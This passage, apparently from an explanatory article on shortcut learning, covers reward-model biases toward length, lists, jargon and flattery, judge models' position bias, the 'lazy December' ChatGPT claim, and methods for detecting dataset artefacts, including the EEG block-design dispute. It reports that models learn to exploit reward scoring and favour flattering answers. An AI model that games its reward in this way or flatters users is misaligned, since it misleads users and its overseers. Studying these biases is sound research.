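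Rebalancing existing demonstrations can also help. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, using a different motion if another book lay on top. Most demonstrations of the horizontal pull had a white background, so the robot often pulled horizontally against a white background even when another book lay on top, and the upper book fell. Its success rate rose from 44% to 84% after the researchers identified the demonstrations behind these failures and rebalanced the data. Tong and colleagues added artificial videos with new backgrounds and lighting, which improved success in unfamiliar surroundings by over 54%. They had to limit the proportion of these videos because too many made the policy less reliable.

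## Which artefacts do language models take from human ratings and text?

A language model also starts by imitating people, because it first learns to predict the next word of text they wrote. Developers then usually train it on people's ratings of its answers. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Any trait that was more common in the chosen answers can raise the score, whether or not it made those answers better.

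### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a rater chooses answer 1 over answer 2 is

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of beating the other, and an answer that leads by 1.39 has an 80% chance. For each pair in the records, training reduces −ln P(chosen beats rejected), which raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's.

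The formula leaves out why the rater chose the answer. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of the winning answers are longer, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by counting words. In the 700,000 pairs they used, about 60% of the chosen answers were longer. A reward model that used only length would therefore score the longer answer higher by ln(60/40) = 0.41.

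Further training can turn this small lead into a strong habit. Developers usually reward high scores but penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the known solution to this trade-off:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by (60/40)¹⁰, or about 58. A model that used to write the long and short versions equally often would now write the long one 98% of the time, although raters chose longer answers only 60% of the time.

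Answer length is a less clear-cut artefact than a surname initial, because longer answers are often more complete and raters then have a good reason to choose them. But a hurried rater may also take length as a sign of care.

### Lists, jargon and flattery

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) sought to separate five traits from quality: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one trait. For each trait, they made 100 pairs and asked three people to judge each pair. They compared the majority verdicts with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same public preference data.

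The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of the cases for jargon and vagueness. Across the five traits, having more of the trait correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices but at −0.12 with people's. The models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but their choices conflicted with people's least on this trait because people liked the lists too.

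These figures record which answer scored higher, but not by how much. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. That justifies a score lead of only 0.18, but when two answers differ in nothing else, a lead of any size decides the comparison. The test therefore shows that jargon raises the score, but not whether it raises it enough to make up for a factual error.

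Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested the commercial language models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. The reward models chose it less often than people did, so a bias in one kind of model may be absent in another.

### Traits nobody thought to look for

A researcher has to suspect a trait before testing for it this way. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead extracted traits from seven preference datasets automatically:

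1. They turned both answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracted one from the other.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that here described each difference with about four features out of 32.
3. A language model looked at examples of each feature and described it in words.
4. A regression estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of winning, compared with an answer of the same length.

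Predictions from these few features achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. On LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. The refusals were often correct responses to harmful requests. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of up to 1,000 pairs of answers that included such a refusal, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Its accuracy on other tests stayed about the same.

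In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centre or left, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. The regression finds only correlations, but they note that a model can learn from those. A reward model could therefore learn a shortcut and mark sustainability down everywhere, including in answers to questions about pollution.

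The datasets also reflect how developers produced the answers. Raters for Community Alignment and another dataset, PRISM, received the same instructions. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model, prompted to express diverse values, and differed more in content. A model can't learn people's preferences about a feature from ratings of answers that never differ in that feature.

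Different groups of raters also have conflicting preferences. Jokes raised an answer's chances of being preferred on Reddit and LMArena but lowered them in HH-RLHF, an early dataset of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers often mix such datasets, so the reward model may learn an average that suits neither group.

### Adding counterexamples

Counterfactual augmentation weakens a shortcut by adding pairs in which someone has deliberately changed one thing. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and answer A, "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one", beats answer B, "A few minutes". Bharadwaj and colleagues would rewrite the losing answer with the unwanted trait and label it as losing again. Liu and colleagues bring in answers to other questions. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), who present a method called CROME in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*,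 have a language model list the qualities that should matter, such as accuracy, and then rewrite an answer to improve or worsen one of them.

| Added pair | Label | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| A, and B rewritten as a bulleted list | A wins | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| A, and a winning answer to a question about Rome | A wins | Liu and colleagues |
| Two answers to other questions, both shown under the egg question | Tie | Liu and colleagues |
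| A, and A with the wrong times | A wins | Srivastava and colleagues |
| A, and A with the wrong times, both shown under a question about Peru | Tie | Srivastava and colleagues |

For a tie, the training error is −½[ln P(1 beats 2) + ln P(2 beats 1)], which is smallest when both answers have the same score.

The number of added pairs matters. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, a list beat an answer without one 65.5% of the time. In 1,000 such pairs the list would win 655 times, and a model that saw nothing else would give it a lead of ln(655/345) = 0.64. Adding 310 pairs in which the list loses brings the lead to zero. Adding 1,000 brings it to −0.72, and the model now penalises lists. (The real effect would be smaller, because the winner of each added pair is also the better answer, which explains part of its win.)

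Retraining the reward models reduced their average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest reductions for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, which was something like an overcorrection. Before retraining, the models' preference for lists was about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery was weaker.

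The method of Liu and colleagues doesn't require anyone to name the trait. A long, neatly formatted, polite answer about Rome loses when the question is about eggs, so traits that help regardless of the question lose their value. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. A language model trained with the new reward model's scores wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416, and its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33% to 52%. Liu and colleagues also planted an artefact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the winning answers in the training data. The reward model trained with their method was then less likely than the ordinary one to pick answers with the phrase when choosing the best of several.

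With this method, accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The method also targets only traits that are independent of the question. This excludes agreement with the user, because a flattering answer repeats the user's opinion and is therefore on topic.

CROME did better on average. With one base model, RewardBench accuracy was 81.2% for ordinary training, 82.5% for Liu and colleagues' method and 87.8% for CROME, with the largest gains on safety and reasoning. In another version of the experiment, CROME did worse than Liu and colleagues' method on difficult chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%). CROME depends on a capable model to write the altered answers. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the smaller Gemma 3 27B, CROME's lead over Liu and colleagues' method shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6.

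Work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists overconfidence, flattery, redundant white space and invented supporting details among the traits that raise scores, and says such biases occur in state-of-the-art reward models. It warns that correcting for length may push the language model towards flattery and a confident tone instead. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of answers, each containing a good answer and one designed to exploit the scoring. It found severe failures on some of the 13 kinds of exploit.

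A model may need only a few examples to learn a trait. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in the data for 5% of the prompts, in both the example answers and the preference pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned all of them. They also examined Dolci, a widely used public preference dataset, unaltered, and found that training on it made a model easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

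### Which answer came first

A reward model can learn that raters favoured whichever answer they saw first if it reads both answers together, but not if it scores one answer at a time, because its input then doesn't include their order. Liu and colleagues used a model that reads both answers, and swapped them at random during training so that position wouldn't predict the rating. Annotators should see posts in different random orders for the same reason.

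Language models used as judges also read the answers together, and their verdicts often depend on the order in which the answers appear. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and in up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

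When the two summaries are swapped, a judge that always chose the first one would reverse its verdict in every pair, and a judge that chose at random would do so in half of them. A reversal rate of 53% could therefore come from a preference for one position or from indecision between similar summaries. Counting how often the judge picks the first position both times, and how often the second, distinguishes these explanations, because random choices would produce the two outcomes about equally often. Earlier studies mostly found a preference for the first position.

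Position bias seems to shrink as models improve. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found it generally worse in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. Models that reasoned at length before answering did almost equally well wherever the relevant information appeared. An attempt to reduce the bias by giving models worked examples with the correct option spread evenly over the positions could increase it in models with fewer than a trillion parameters.

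Position bias may come from the architecture of language models. Most use a causal mask, so each word can draw on earlier words but not later ones. When a model compares two answers, the first can therefore affect how it represents the second, but not the other way round. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) adds two further causes. Models pay disproportionate attention to the first few words of any text, and the usual ways of encoding position make attention depend on the distance between words. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) combines several such mechanisms in a mathematical model. It predicts that words at the beginning and end of a text often have the most influence, and it closely matched the measured influence in 30 combinations of models and datasets.

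The first answer can influence a judge more without being the one it prefers. If that answer contains an obvious mistake, a judge that gives it more attention may be more likely to reject it. The causal mask alone also can't determine the size of the position bias, since reasoning at length nearly removes the bias in models that still have the mask.

The clearest evidence that position bias comes from training data is an experiment on dense retrievers, models that search for relevant passages by comparing embeddings. In a popular training set for them, the relevant text tends to come early in the document. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) trained eight models with different architectures on datasets that controlled where the relevant text appeared, and the direction of the bias followed that position. This is strong evidence that retrievers learn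 the bias from data, but they don't choose between two answers as judges do, so the result may not carry over to judges.

*LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026), on language models that sort search results, proposes that both causes contribute:

architecture → preference for early passages ← uneven training data

To find out why a judge model favours answers in one position, researchers could train copies of it on the same pairs of answers, with the better answer always first, always second, or first half the time. If the preference reverses when the order does, the training data determine its direction. If the copy trained on balanced data still favours one position, the preference comes from the architecture or from the text used in the model's earlier training. Repeating the experiment with randomly initialised networks would remove the effect of that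 earlier training.

### Does a chatbot do less work in December?

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, giving shorter answers or leaving tasks unfinished. OpenAI replied that this wasn't intentional and it was looking into a fix, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* Some users suggested that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December, and did the same because its hidden instructions included the date.

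Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, tested whether the month given in GPT-4 Turbo's instructions affects the length of its responses. He gave the model the same programming task 477 times with instructions that said it was May and 477 times with instructions that said it was December. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, about 5% shorter. A t-test put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance below 0.0000003.

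Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, objected that the lengths did not follow the bell curve that a t-test assumes. He reran the experiment with a different test and found no significant difference, according to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* His objection to the t-test is minor, because with 477 answers in each group the averages roughly follow a bell curve even if individual lengths don't. The failed replication matters more, provided it was large enough. Lynch's figures imply a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, and detecting a difference of that size four times out of five takes roughly 140 answers for each month.

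A bigger weakness is that Lynch used one task and two dates, so even a real difference might not be due to the season. Almost any change in the instructions can alter a model's answers, and another task might have produced longer answers for December. The explanation also requires human writing dated in December to be shorter or less thorough, which Lynch didn't check.

A later study, *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026), varied only the date in the instructions of six open models and removed all randomness from the answers. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of test questions switched between right and wrong. Answer length changed by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. Some answers got longer and others shorter, so these figures can't be compared directly with Lynch's difference between two averages, but they show that a date can affect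 length without any holiday being involved.

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested nine models with every date of 2024. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions differed by up to 6 points between a model's best and worst dates, but the median correlation between accuracy and the date was 0.02. That correlation could miss a dip confined to December, but different models didn't tend to do badly on the same dates. Two models were both above or both below their yearly averages on 51% of dates, about what chance would produce. However, measuring accuracy would not detect lazy answers that were short but correct.

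In one seasonal result, Zahran and colleagues found that the dates that changed a small Llama model's output most were in mid-December and mid-January. They measured how different the output was, not whether it was shorter or worse. For two other models, the year mattered more than the month.

The evidence for a December slowdown is weak because it rests on one task and one model from 2023, and the effect did not replicate. A proper test would give current models many different tasks with stated dates from every month, and measure answer length and how much of each task the models complete.

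## How can a shortcut be found?

Finding out whether a chatbot does less work in December takes an experiment. For many other suspected shortcuts, a developer can start by checking how well the process variables in existing records predict the label. But a model may ignore a process variable that predicts well or rely on one that nobody recorded, so the developer needs further tests to establish what the model uses.

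### A model that sees only the process

A process-only baseline is a model trained only on process variables, such as the hour, the weekday, the queue position and the scanner. The developer trains it on the same cases as the full model and compares the two on held-back cases. If the baseline is nearly as accurate, as it was with the hip X-rays, the full model's accuracy is no evidence that it has learned anything about the substance of the cases.

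A baseline that does no better than guessing is reassuring only if it could have found the pattern. In the parole rulings, a baseline that multiplies the hour by a single weight would find almost nothing, but one given the time since the judge's last break would do much better.

A successful baseline doesn't prove that the full model uses the same signal. The model in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* uses blood tests from patients with ovarian cancer or multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, to predict which of 162 complications will newly appear in their records within two years. Its average AUROC was 0.734, while a baseline that used only the number of measurements and the period they covered reached 0.649. The baseline thus achieved 64% of the full model's improvement over guessing (0.149 out of 0.234), which might suggest that the full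 model relies mostly on the number of blood tests.

The researchers then swapped the values of different blood tests. This left the number and spacing of the measurements unchanged, but the AUROC fell to 0.57. A model that relied only on the counts would have stayed at about 0.65, so this one must depend on the values. It may also use the counts, because the nonsensical values could mask their effect.

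### Test cases matched on the process

The next step is to test the model on cases in which the process variable no longer predicts the label, as Badgeley and colleagues did when they matched the hip X-rays. A large fall in accuracy, like the one they found, suggests that the model relied on the matched variables.

The fall in score after matching can overstate how much the model relies on the shortcut, because patients who share a scanner and a priority flag are also more alike medically, which makes the task harder for any model. Matching also discards many cases, which makes the score less precise. With 100 fractured and 100 healthy hips, a model that only guesses can easily score between 0.42 and 0.58.

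The choice of matching variables matters even more. Iannelli (2026), in *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*, examined whether a chatbot's answers lead people to search more on Google. The data came from people who had agreed to share their web activity. After an answer that followed a spell of browsing, they made 2.87 more searches per hour than at ordinary moments. But somebody who is planning a trip may open hotel pages, ask the chatbot about a neighbourhood and then run several searches, all as part of the same plan:

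question to the chatbot ← burst of planning → searches

To measure this, Iannelli inserted fake timestamps at moments when the same person had been similarly active but had received no answer. The fake timestamps accounted for 76% of the apparent effect. Comparing people with others who had been about as active over the previous 30 days, a common method, hardly helped, as the fake timestamps still accounted for 75%. Comparing each answer with moments when the same person had browsed and searched similarly in the preceding half hour removed most of this error. The increase shrank to 0.79 searches per hour, and the fake timestamps showed almost none.

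### Changing only the time or the position

A developer can also test directly whether the output depends on the timestamp, the position in the list or the order of the rows by changing one of these in a single case and keeping everything else the same. The test needs no labels. For example, a developer can swap the order of two answers shown to a judge model.

Huang, Yao and colleagues used this test in *Put the World Back* (November 2026) to check for the opposite problem, that language models ignore timestamps when they should use them. In one task, the models saw the plays of a basketball game in order, with one missing, and a table of scores with the missing play's row marked. They had to choose the missing play from four candidates. In the other, they saw several news summaries, a series of numbers rating events from conflict to cooperation, and a shuffled list of times. They had to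 choose the true order of the events from four options.

| Timestamps | Basketball, GLM-5.3-Flash | Basketball, Sonnet 5 | News, GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.3% | 98.0% | 52% |
| Replaced by time differences | 98.7% | 96.7% | 40% |
| Removed | 94.7% | 94.7% | 12% |
| Attached to the wrong events | 86.7% | 88.7% | 32% |

The basketball models barely needed the timestamps, since the order of the plays and the marked row already showed where the missing play belonged. In the news task, removing the timestamps lowered GLM-5.3-Flash's accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often failed to choose any option. Sonnet 5 still got 43% right without them, probably because it had memorised the events.

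Huang and colleagues also had a language model classify how GLM-5.3-Flash reached its answers. When the times belonged to the wrong events, only 1% of its basketball answers and about a third of its news answers showed that it had detected the mismatch. A model's written reasoning may not fully reflect how it reached an answer, but these figures are consistent with the accuracies.

The basketball task also shows how the test can miss a shortcut. A model can rely on timing even if its output doesn't change, because something else in the record may reveal the time. Changing a blood test's hour from 4 a.m. to 4 p.m. has little effect on a model that recognises the night doctor's name. Changing both is better, but more edits make it more likely that the case could never occur, and a model's response to an impossible case is weak evidence of how it handles real ones.

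Average accuracy can also hide a model's response to a changed date. If the new date turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the average stays the same. It is therefore better to count how many outputs change, and to compare that number with how many change after a trivial edit, such as adding an extra space.

### Later periods, other places and new schedules

Held-out cases from the same records contain the same artefacts, so a developer should also test the model on records from a later period or another institution. The sharpest test compares the model's performance before and after a change of schedule. If a hospital starts testing every patient on admission, a test order no longer reflects a clinician's suspicion. A model that relied on that suspicion should get worse at once, even though the patients and staff are much the same as the month before.

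The cancer model shows how hard the other versions are to interpret. Its average AUROC for groups of complications was 0.72 on records from before 2013, 0.66 for 2013 to 2018 and 0.75 from 2019 on. This apparent stability doesn't show how the model would perform in deployment, because the researchers had assigned patients to training and testing at random, so the model had already trained on records from all three periods. A test that imitated deployment would train the model on the earlier records and have it predict the later ones.

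On records from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, the same model's AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.56 for fungal infections and from 0.66 to 0.56 for bacterial ones. For kidney disease it fell only from 0.74 to 0.69, and for diabetes it stayed at 0.65. A shortcut for infections could produce this pattern, but so could differences in the labels. German and American hospitals follow different rules for recording the germ behind an infection, and their payment systems encourage them to record different illnesses. The Boston patients were also acutely ill inpatients, whereas many of the original patients were in long-term treatment. The researchers conclude that the diagnosis codes alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

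Stable accuracy at a second site can also be misleading. If both hospitals schedule their most difficult operations first, a model that relies on the time slot will stay accurate at the second.

If clinicians may already have suspected the diagnosis, a developer can leave a gap between the last input and the outcome. When all events in the first 90 days were excluded, the cancer model's AUROC was unchanged for death and fell by 0.06 for bacterial infections, so tests in the final weeks did not account for most of its accuracy. But the gap also removes some patients who fall ill repeatedly. Of the kidney disease cases it excluded, 42% had another such event later.

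### Collecting the data again in random order

All these tests are attempts to work around the link between process and label, whereas collecting new data in random order breaks it. The best-known example is a dispute over whether a computer can tell from a person's brain signals what kind of object they are looking at.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported an experiment in which six people looked at 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 classes such as pandas, pizzas and grand pianos. Each photograph appeared for half a second, and all 50 from a class were shown in a single block, followed by ten seconds of blank screen. A network trained on 80% of the responses classified 82.9% of the test responses correctly, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

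EEG signals drift, so two responses recorded close together resemble each other whatever the person sees. Since each class had its own 25 seconds, a network could name the class by recognising when the response took place:

class of the picture → time of recording → drift in the signal

The random split could not expose this, because the test responses came from the same blocks as the training responses.

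Li, Johansen and colleagues, in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, repeated the experiment with six new participants, who saw the pictures both in blocks and in random order. In the block recordings, accuracy could be as high as in the original study. In the random-order recordings, every classifier they tried performed at chance. They then carried out several further checks:

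- They took the random-order recordings and gave all the responses in a block the same arbitrary label, although the pictures showed different things. Accuracy rose far above chance.
- They trained on one block recording of a participant and tested on another in which the classes came in a different sequence. Accuracy fell to chance.
- They filtered the slowest waves out of the original recordings. The accuracy of the original network, about 93% on the published version of the data, fell to about 32%.

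Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues replied on behalf of the original study in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They accepted that slow drift had inflated the 82.9% accuracy because they had mistakenly used unfiltered signals. When they filtered the signals to a high-frequency band, the original network reached 21.8% and a newer one 48.8%, which they considered too high for drift to explain.

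They supported this with the blank screens between blocks. If a network recognises the time of recording, it should assign the signal from a blank screen to the class just before or just after it. Two of the 40 answers count as right, so chance is 5%, and the networks scored between 3.8% and 9.1%.

Palazzo and colleagues also blamed the strong drift in Li and colleagues' data on their procedure. Li and colleagues' participants had watched pictures for over 23 minutes without a reported break, compared with about four minutes per session in the original study, and had probably stopped paying attention. Li and colleagues had also analysed each participant separately, whereas pooling several people makes it harder for a network to use any one person's drift. When Palazzo and colleagues made their own random-order recordings and gave each block an arbitrary label, accuracy with pooled data was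 at most 15.8%, compared with the 53.3% Li and colleagues had reported.

The reply makes a good case that the size of the effect depends on how researchers record and analyse the signals, but it is less convincing as a defence of the 48.8%. The test responses still came from the same blocks as the training responses, and filtering out slow waves doesn't stop the strength of the fast ones from drifting. The blank-screen test is the best evidence for the defence, but a network trained only on responses to pictures may not detect the same drift when there is no picture. In the random-order recordings by Palazzo and colleagues, where class was not tied to time, all four networks performed at chance with the correct labels. Palazzo and colleagues argue that a random sequence weakens the brain's response to each picture. That may be true, but they still have no above-chance result that the time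 of recording couldn't have helped produce.

Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, tested whether the problem was just a lack of data. One man looked at 40,000 pictures in random order over ten sessions, 20 times as many as each participant in the original study. The best classifier reached 7.0% accuracy, which is clearly above chance, so the signals do contain a little information about the pictures. The original network and the one that had reached 48.8% did no better than guessing. The average signal in each of the 100 recordings showed a clear response to the pictures, so the man was evidently still looking at them. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the EEG signal "encodes a clock".

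Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, tested decoding on recordings that contained no brain activity. They attached electrodes to ten watermelons, recorded each for over an hour and divided the recordings into blocks, as they would for people looking at pictures. A simple network assigned the watermelons' signals to the 40 supposed classes with 88.8% accuracy.

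| Recordings | Researchers | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, unfiltered | Spampinato and colleagues | Class of the picture | 82.9% |
| The same blocks, filtered | Palazzo and colleagues | Class of the picture | 21.8% (original network), 48.8% (newer network) |
| Random order | Li and colleagues | Class of the picture | Chance |
| Random order | Li and colleagues | One arbitrary label per block | 53.3% |
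| Random order | Palazzo and colleagues | Class of the picture | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Random order | Palazzo and colleagues | One arbitrary label per block | 5.1% to 15.8% |
| Random order, 40,000 pictures | Ahmed and colleagues | Class of the picture | Up to 7.0% |
| Watermelons | Xu and colleagues | One arbitrary label per block | 88.8% |

The watermelon results show that the time of recording alone can produce such a score, though the original network may also have used other information. Together with the random-order results, they make it very likely that most of the 82.9% came from the time of recording.

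A developer can test for a shortcut without making new recordings by keeping each block entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, provided each class has more than one block. Xu and colleagues did this for two other tasks, in which the recordings were labelled as if the melons had felt emotions or listened to speech. Accuracy fell from 89% and 83% to chance.

The pattern of errors can also point to a shortcut. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) discusses a dataset in which participants wrote all the examples of a letter in one period. The classifier tended to confuse neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, as well as letters that people write in similar ways. If the participants wrote the letters in alphabetical order, these errors suggest that the classifier recognised the time of recording.

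### Jumps at round numbers

With a table of patient records, a developer can train a model whose workings are easy to inspect. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

log-odds of death = f₁(age) + f₂(blood value) + f₃(temperature) + …

Each curve can take any shape, and a doctor can inspect it. Most diseases get worse gradually, so the risk should rise gradually too. A sudden step at a round number suggests that clinicians acted differently beyond that number.

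Suppose a hospital starts a treatment when a blood value reaches 100. Patients just below 100 go untreated and 12% of them die, while patients just above 100 get the treatment and 7% die. The model's curve for the log-odds of death therefore drops by 0.59 at 100. This drop is correct as a prediction for this hospital, but a model that advises on who needs treatment would rate a patient at 101 as safer than one at 99, and might recommend withholding the treatment that lowered the risk.

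Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues reported such steps in 2022, in *Death by Round Numbers*. They also found that patients with moderately raised creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, were more likely to die than those with severely raised creatinine, whom doctors treat more aggressively.

A step may have a harmless cause, such as a laboratory that rounds its results. A developer can also miss a real shortcut, because a model that smooths its curves will hide a step, and two closely related inputs may split the step so that neither curve looks odd. The curves describe only the additive model. A neural network trained on the same records could have learned the same step, but the developer would have to test this by moving a patient's value across the threshold.

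### Ranking what a dataset gives away

The tests described so far mostly check for a shortcut that someone already suspects. A dataset audit instead ranks every recorded attribute by how likely it is to become a shortcut. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, an audit developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. G-AUDIT extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier method for medical images, to text and tables.

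G-AUDIT gives each attribute two scores. Its utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces the uncertainty about the label:

utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. In the repair shop, where half the phones are faulty, the uncertainty about a phone is 1 bit. Knowing the appointment slot, which is right 90% of the time, reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the slot has a utility of 0.53. The battery reading, which is right 80% of the time, has a utility of 0.28.

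The other score, detectability, measures how well a separate model can predict the attribute from the input. An attribute with high utility is harmless if the input contains no trace of it.

Detectability is easy to overestimate. In the repair shop, guessing the slot from the battery reading would be right 74% of the time, but only because a bad reading suggests a fault and faulty phones come in the afternoon. The reading contains no trace of the schedule itself. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train a separate detector for each label when the label causes the input, as a fault causes a bad reading. In a detector trained only on faulty phones, the battery reading would not help predict the slot.

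They skip this step when the input causes the label, because grouping cases by their outcome can create links that don't otherwise exist. If injury and disease are unrelated but both can kill, then among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had the disease.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to about 25,000 photographs of skin lesions that doctors use to train cancer detectors:

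| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the photograph | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three facts about how the photograph was made rank highest, probably because they reveal which clinic or camera it came from. The detector could recognise the original height even though the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. Mathias Unberath, one of the developers, gives an example in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026). A cancer clinic and a general skin clinic use different cameras, and the cancer clinic often places a ruler next to the lesion to track its growth. A model can then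 learn to associate the ruler and the camera with cancer.

The utilities in the table look tiny, so Drenkow and colleagues tested how much attributes with such small utilities could harm a model. They added an artificial mark to the images and varied how often it agreed with the diagnosis. They trained a model on these images, then tested it on images in which the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark was as informative as the year or the image size, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and the correlation reversed completely.

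A high rank is only a reason to look more closely, because core features also score highly on both measures. Someone who knows the field has to decide which attributes are legitimate. The audit also examines only the data, so it doesn't show whether a particular model uses these attributes.

### Varying what the model encodes

A developer can examine the model itself with a probe. The developer freezes the trained network, replaces its last layer and trains only the new layer to predict an attribute. Drenkow and colleagues did this with a network trained to recognise skin cancer. Their probe identified the year of the photograph with an F1 score of 0.98 (missed cases and false alarms both lower the score, and 1 is the best value). The network had therefore kept information about the year, but it may not have used that information to recognise cancer.

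Shortcut testing, which Brown and colleagues proposed in 2023, varies how strongly the model encodes the attribute. The developer trains several versions of a network with two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the attribute. Training rewards some versions for encoding the attribute and penalises others for it. The developer then checks whether the model's errors change with the strength of the encoding.

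Suppose a fracture model misses more fractures on the clinic's scanner than on the emergency scanner, and that versions of the model differ in how strongly they encode the scanner. If the difference in missed fractures grows from 2 to 10 percentage points as the encoding gets stronger, the model is probably using the scanner as a shortcut. If the difference stays at 6 points in every version, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as blurrier images from the clinic.

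Shortcut testing depends on changing a network's encoding of the attribute without changing much else. A network prevented from encoding the scanner might also lose details of the bone that look different on each machine, and that loss would also change its errors. The test also requires a label for the attribute in every training case, and many rounds of training.

### Shortcuts that nobody recorded

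All eight tests work best when the developer already has a variable in mind. Explanation maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, but Adebayo and colleagues found in 2022 that such explanations were ineffective at revealing shortcuts the user didn't already know about, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. The explanations could also wrongly suggest that a model relied on an artefact. Even when a map highlights the hip joint, the model may still be responding to how a particular scanner renders bone.

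A developer also can't match cases on a variable that is missing from the records. Iannelli simulated web activity in which chatbot answers had no effect on searches, but their timing depended on details not used in the matching, such as the time since the last page view. The matched comparison still showed an effect. A check with a realistic number of fake timestamps couldn't distinguish this failure from successful matching. Detecting it required coarser matching and 50 to 200 times as many fake timestamps as real events, and even that didn't work reliably for every kind of event. Fake timestamps also come from the logs, so they can't reproduce the influence of an intention that was never logged.

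Sometimes the only way to learn about such a variable is to ask the people who did the work, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard did with the parole hearings.

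## Is it always wrong to use a non-causal regularity?

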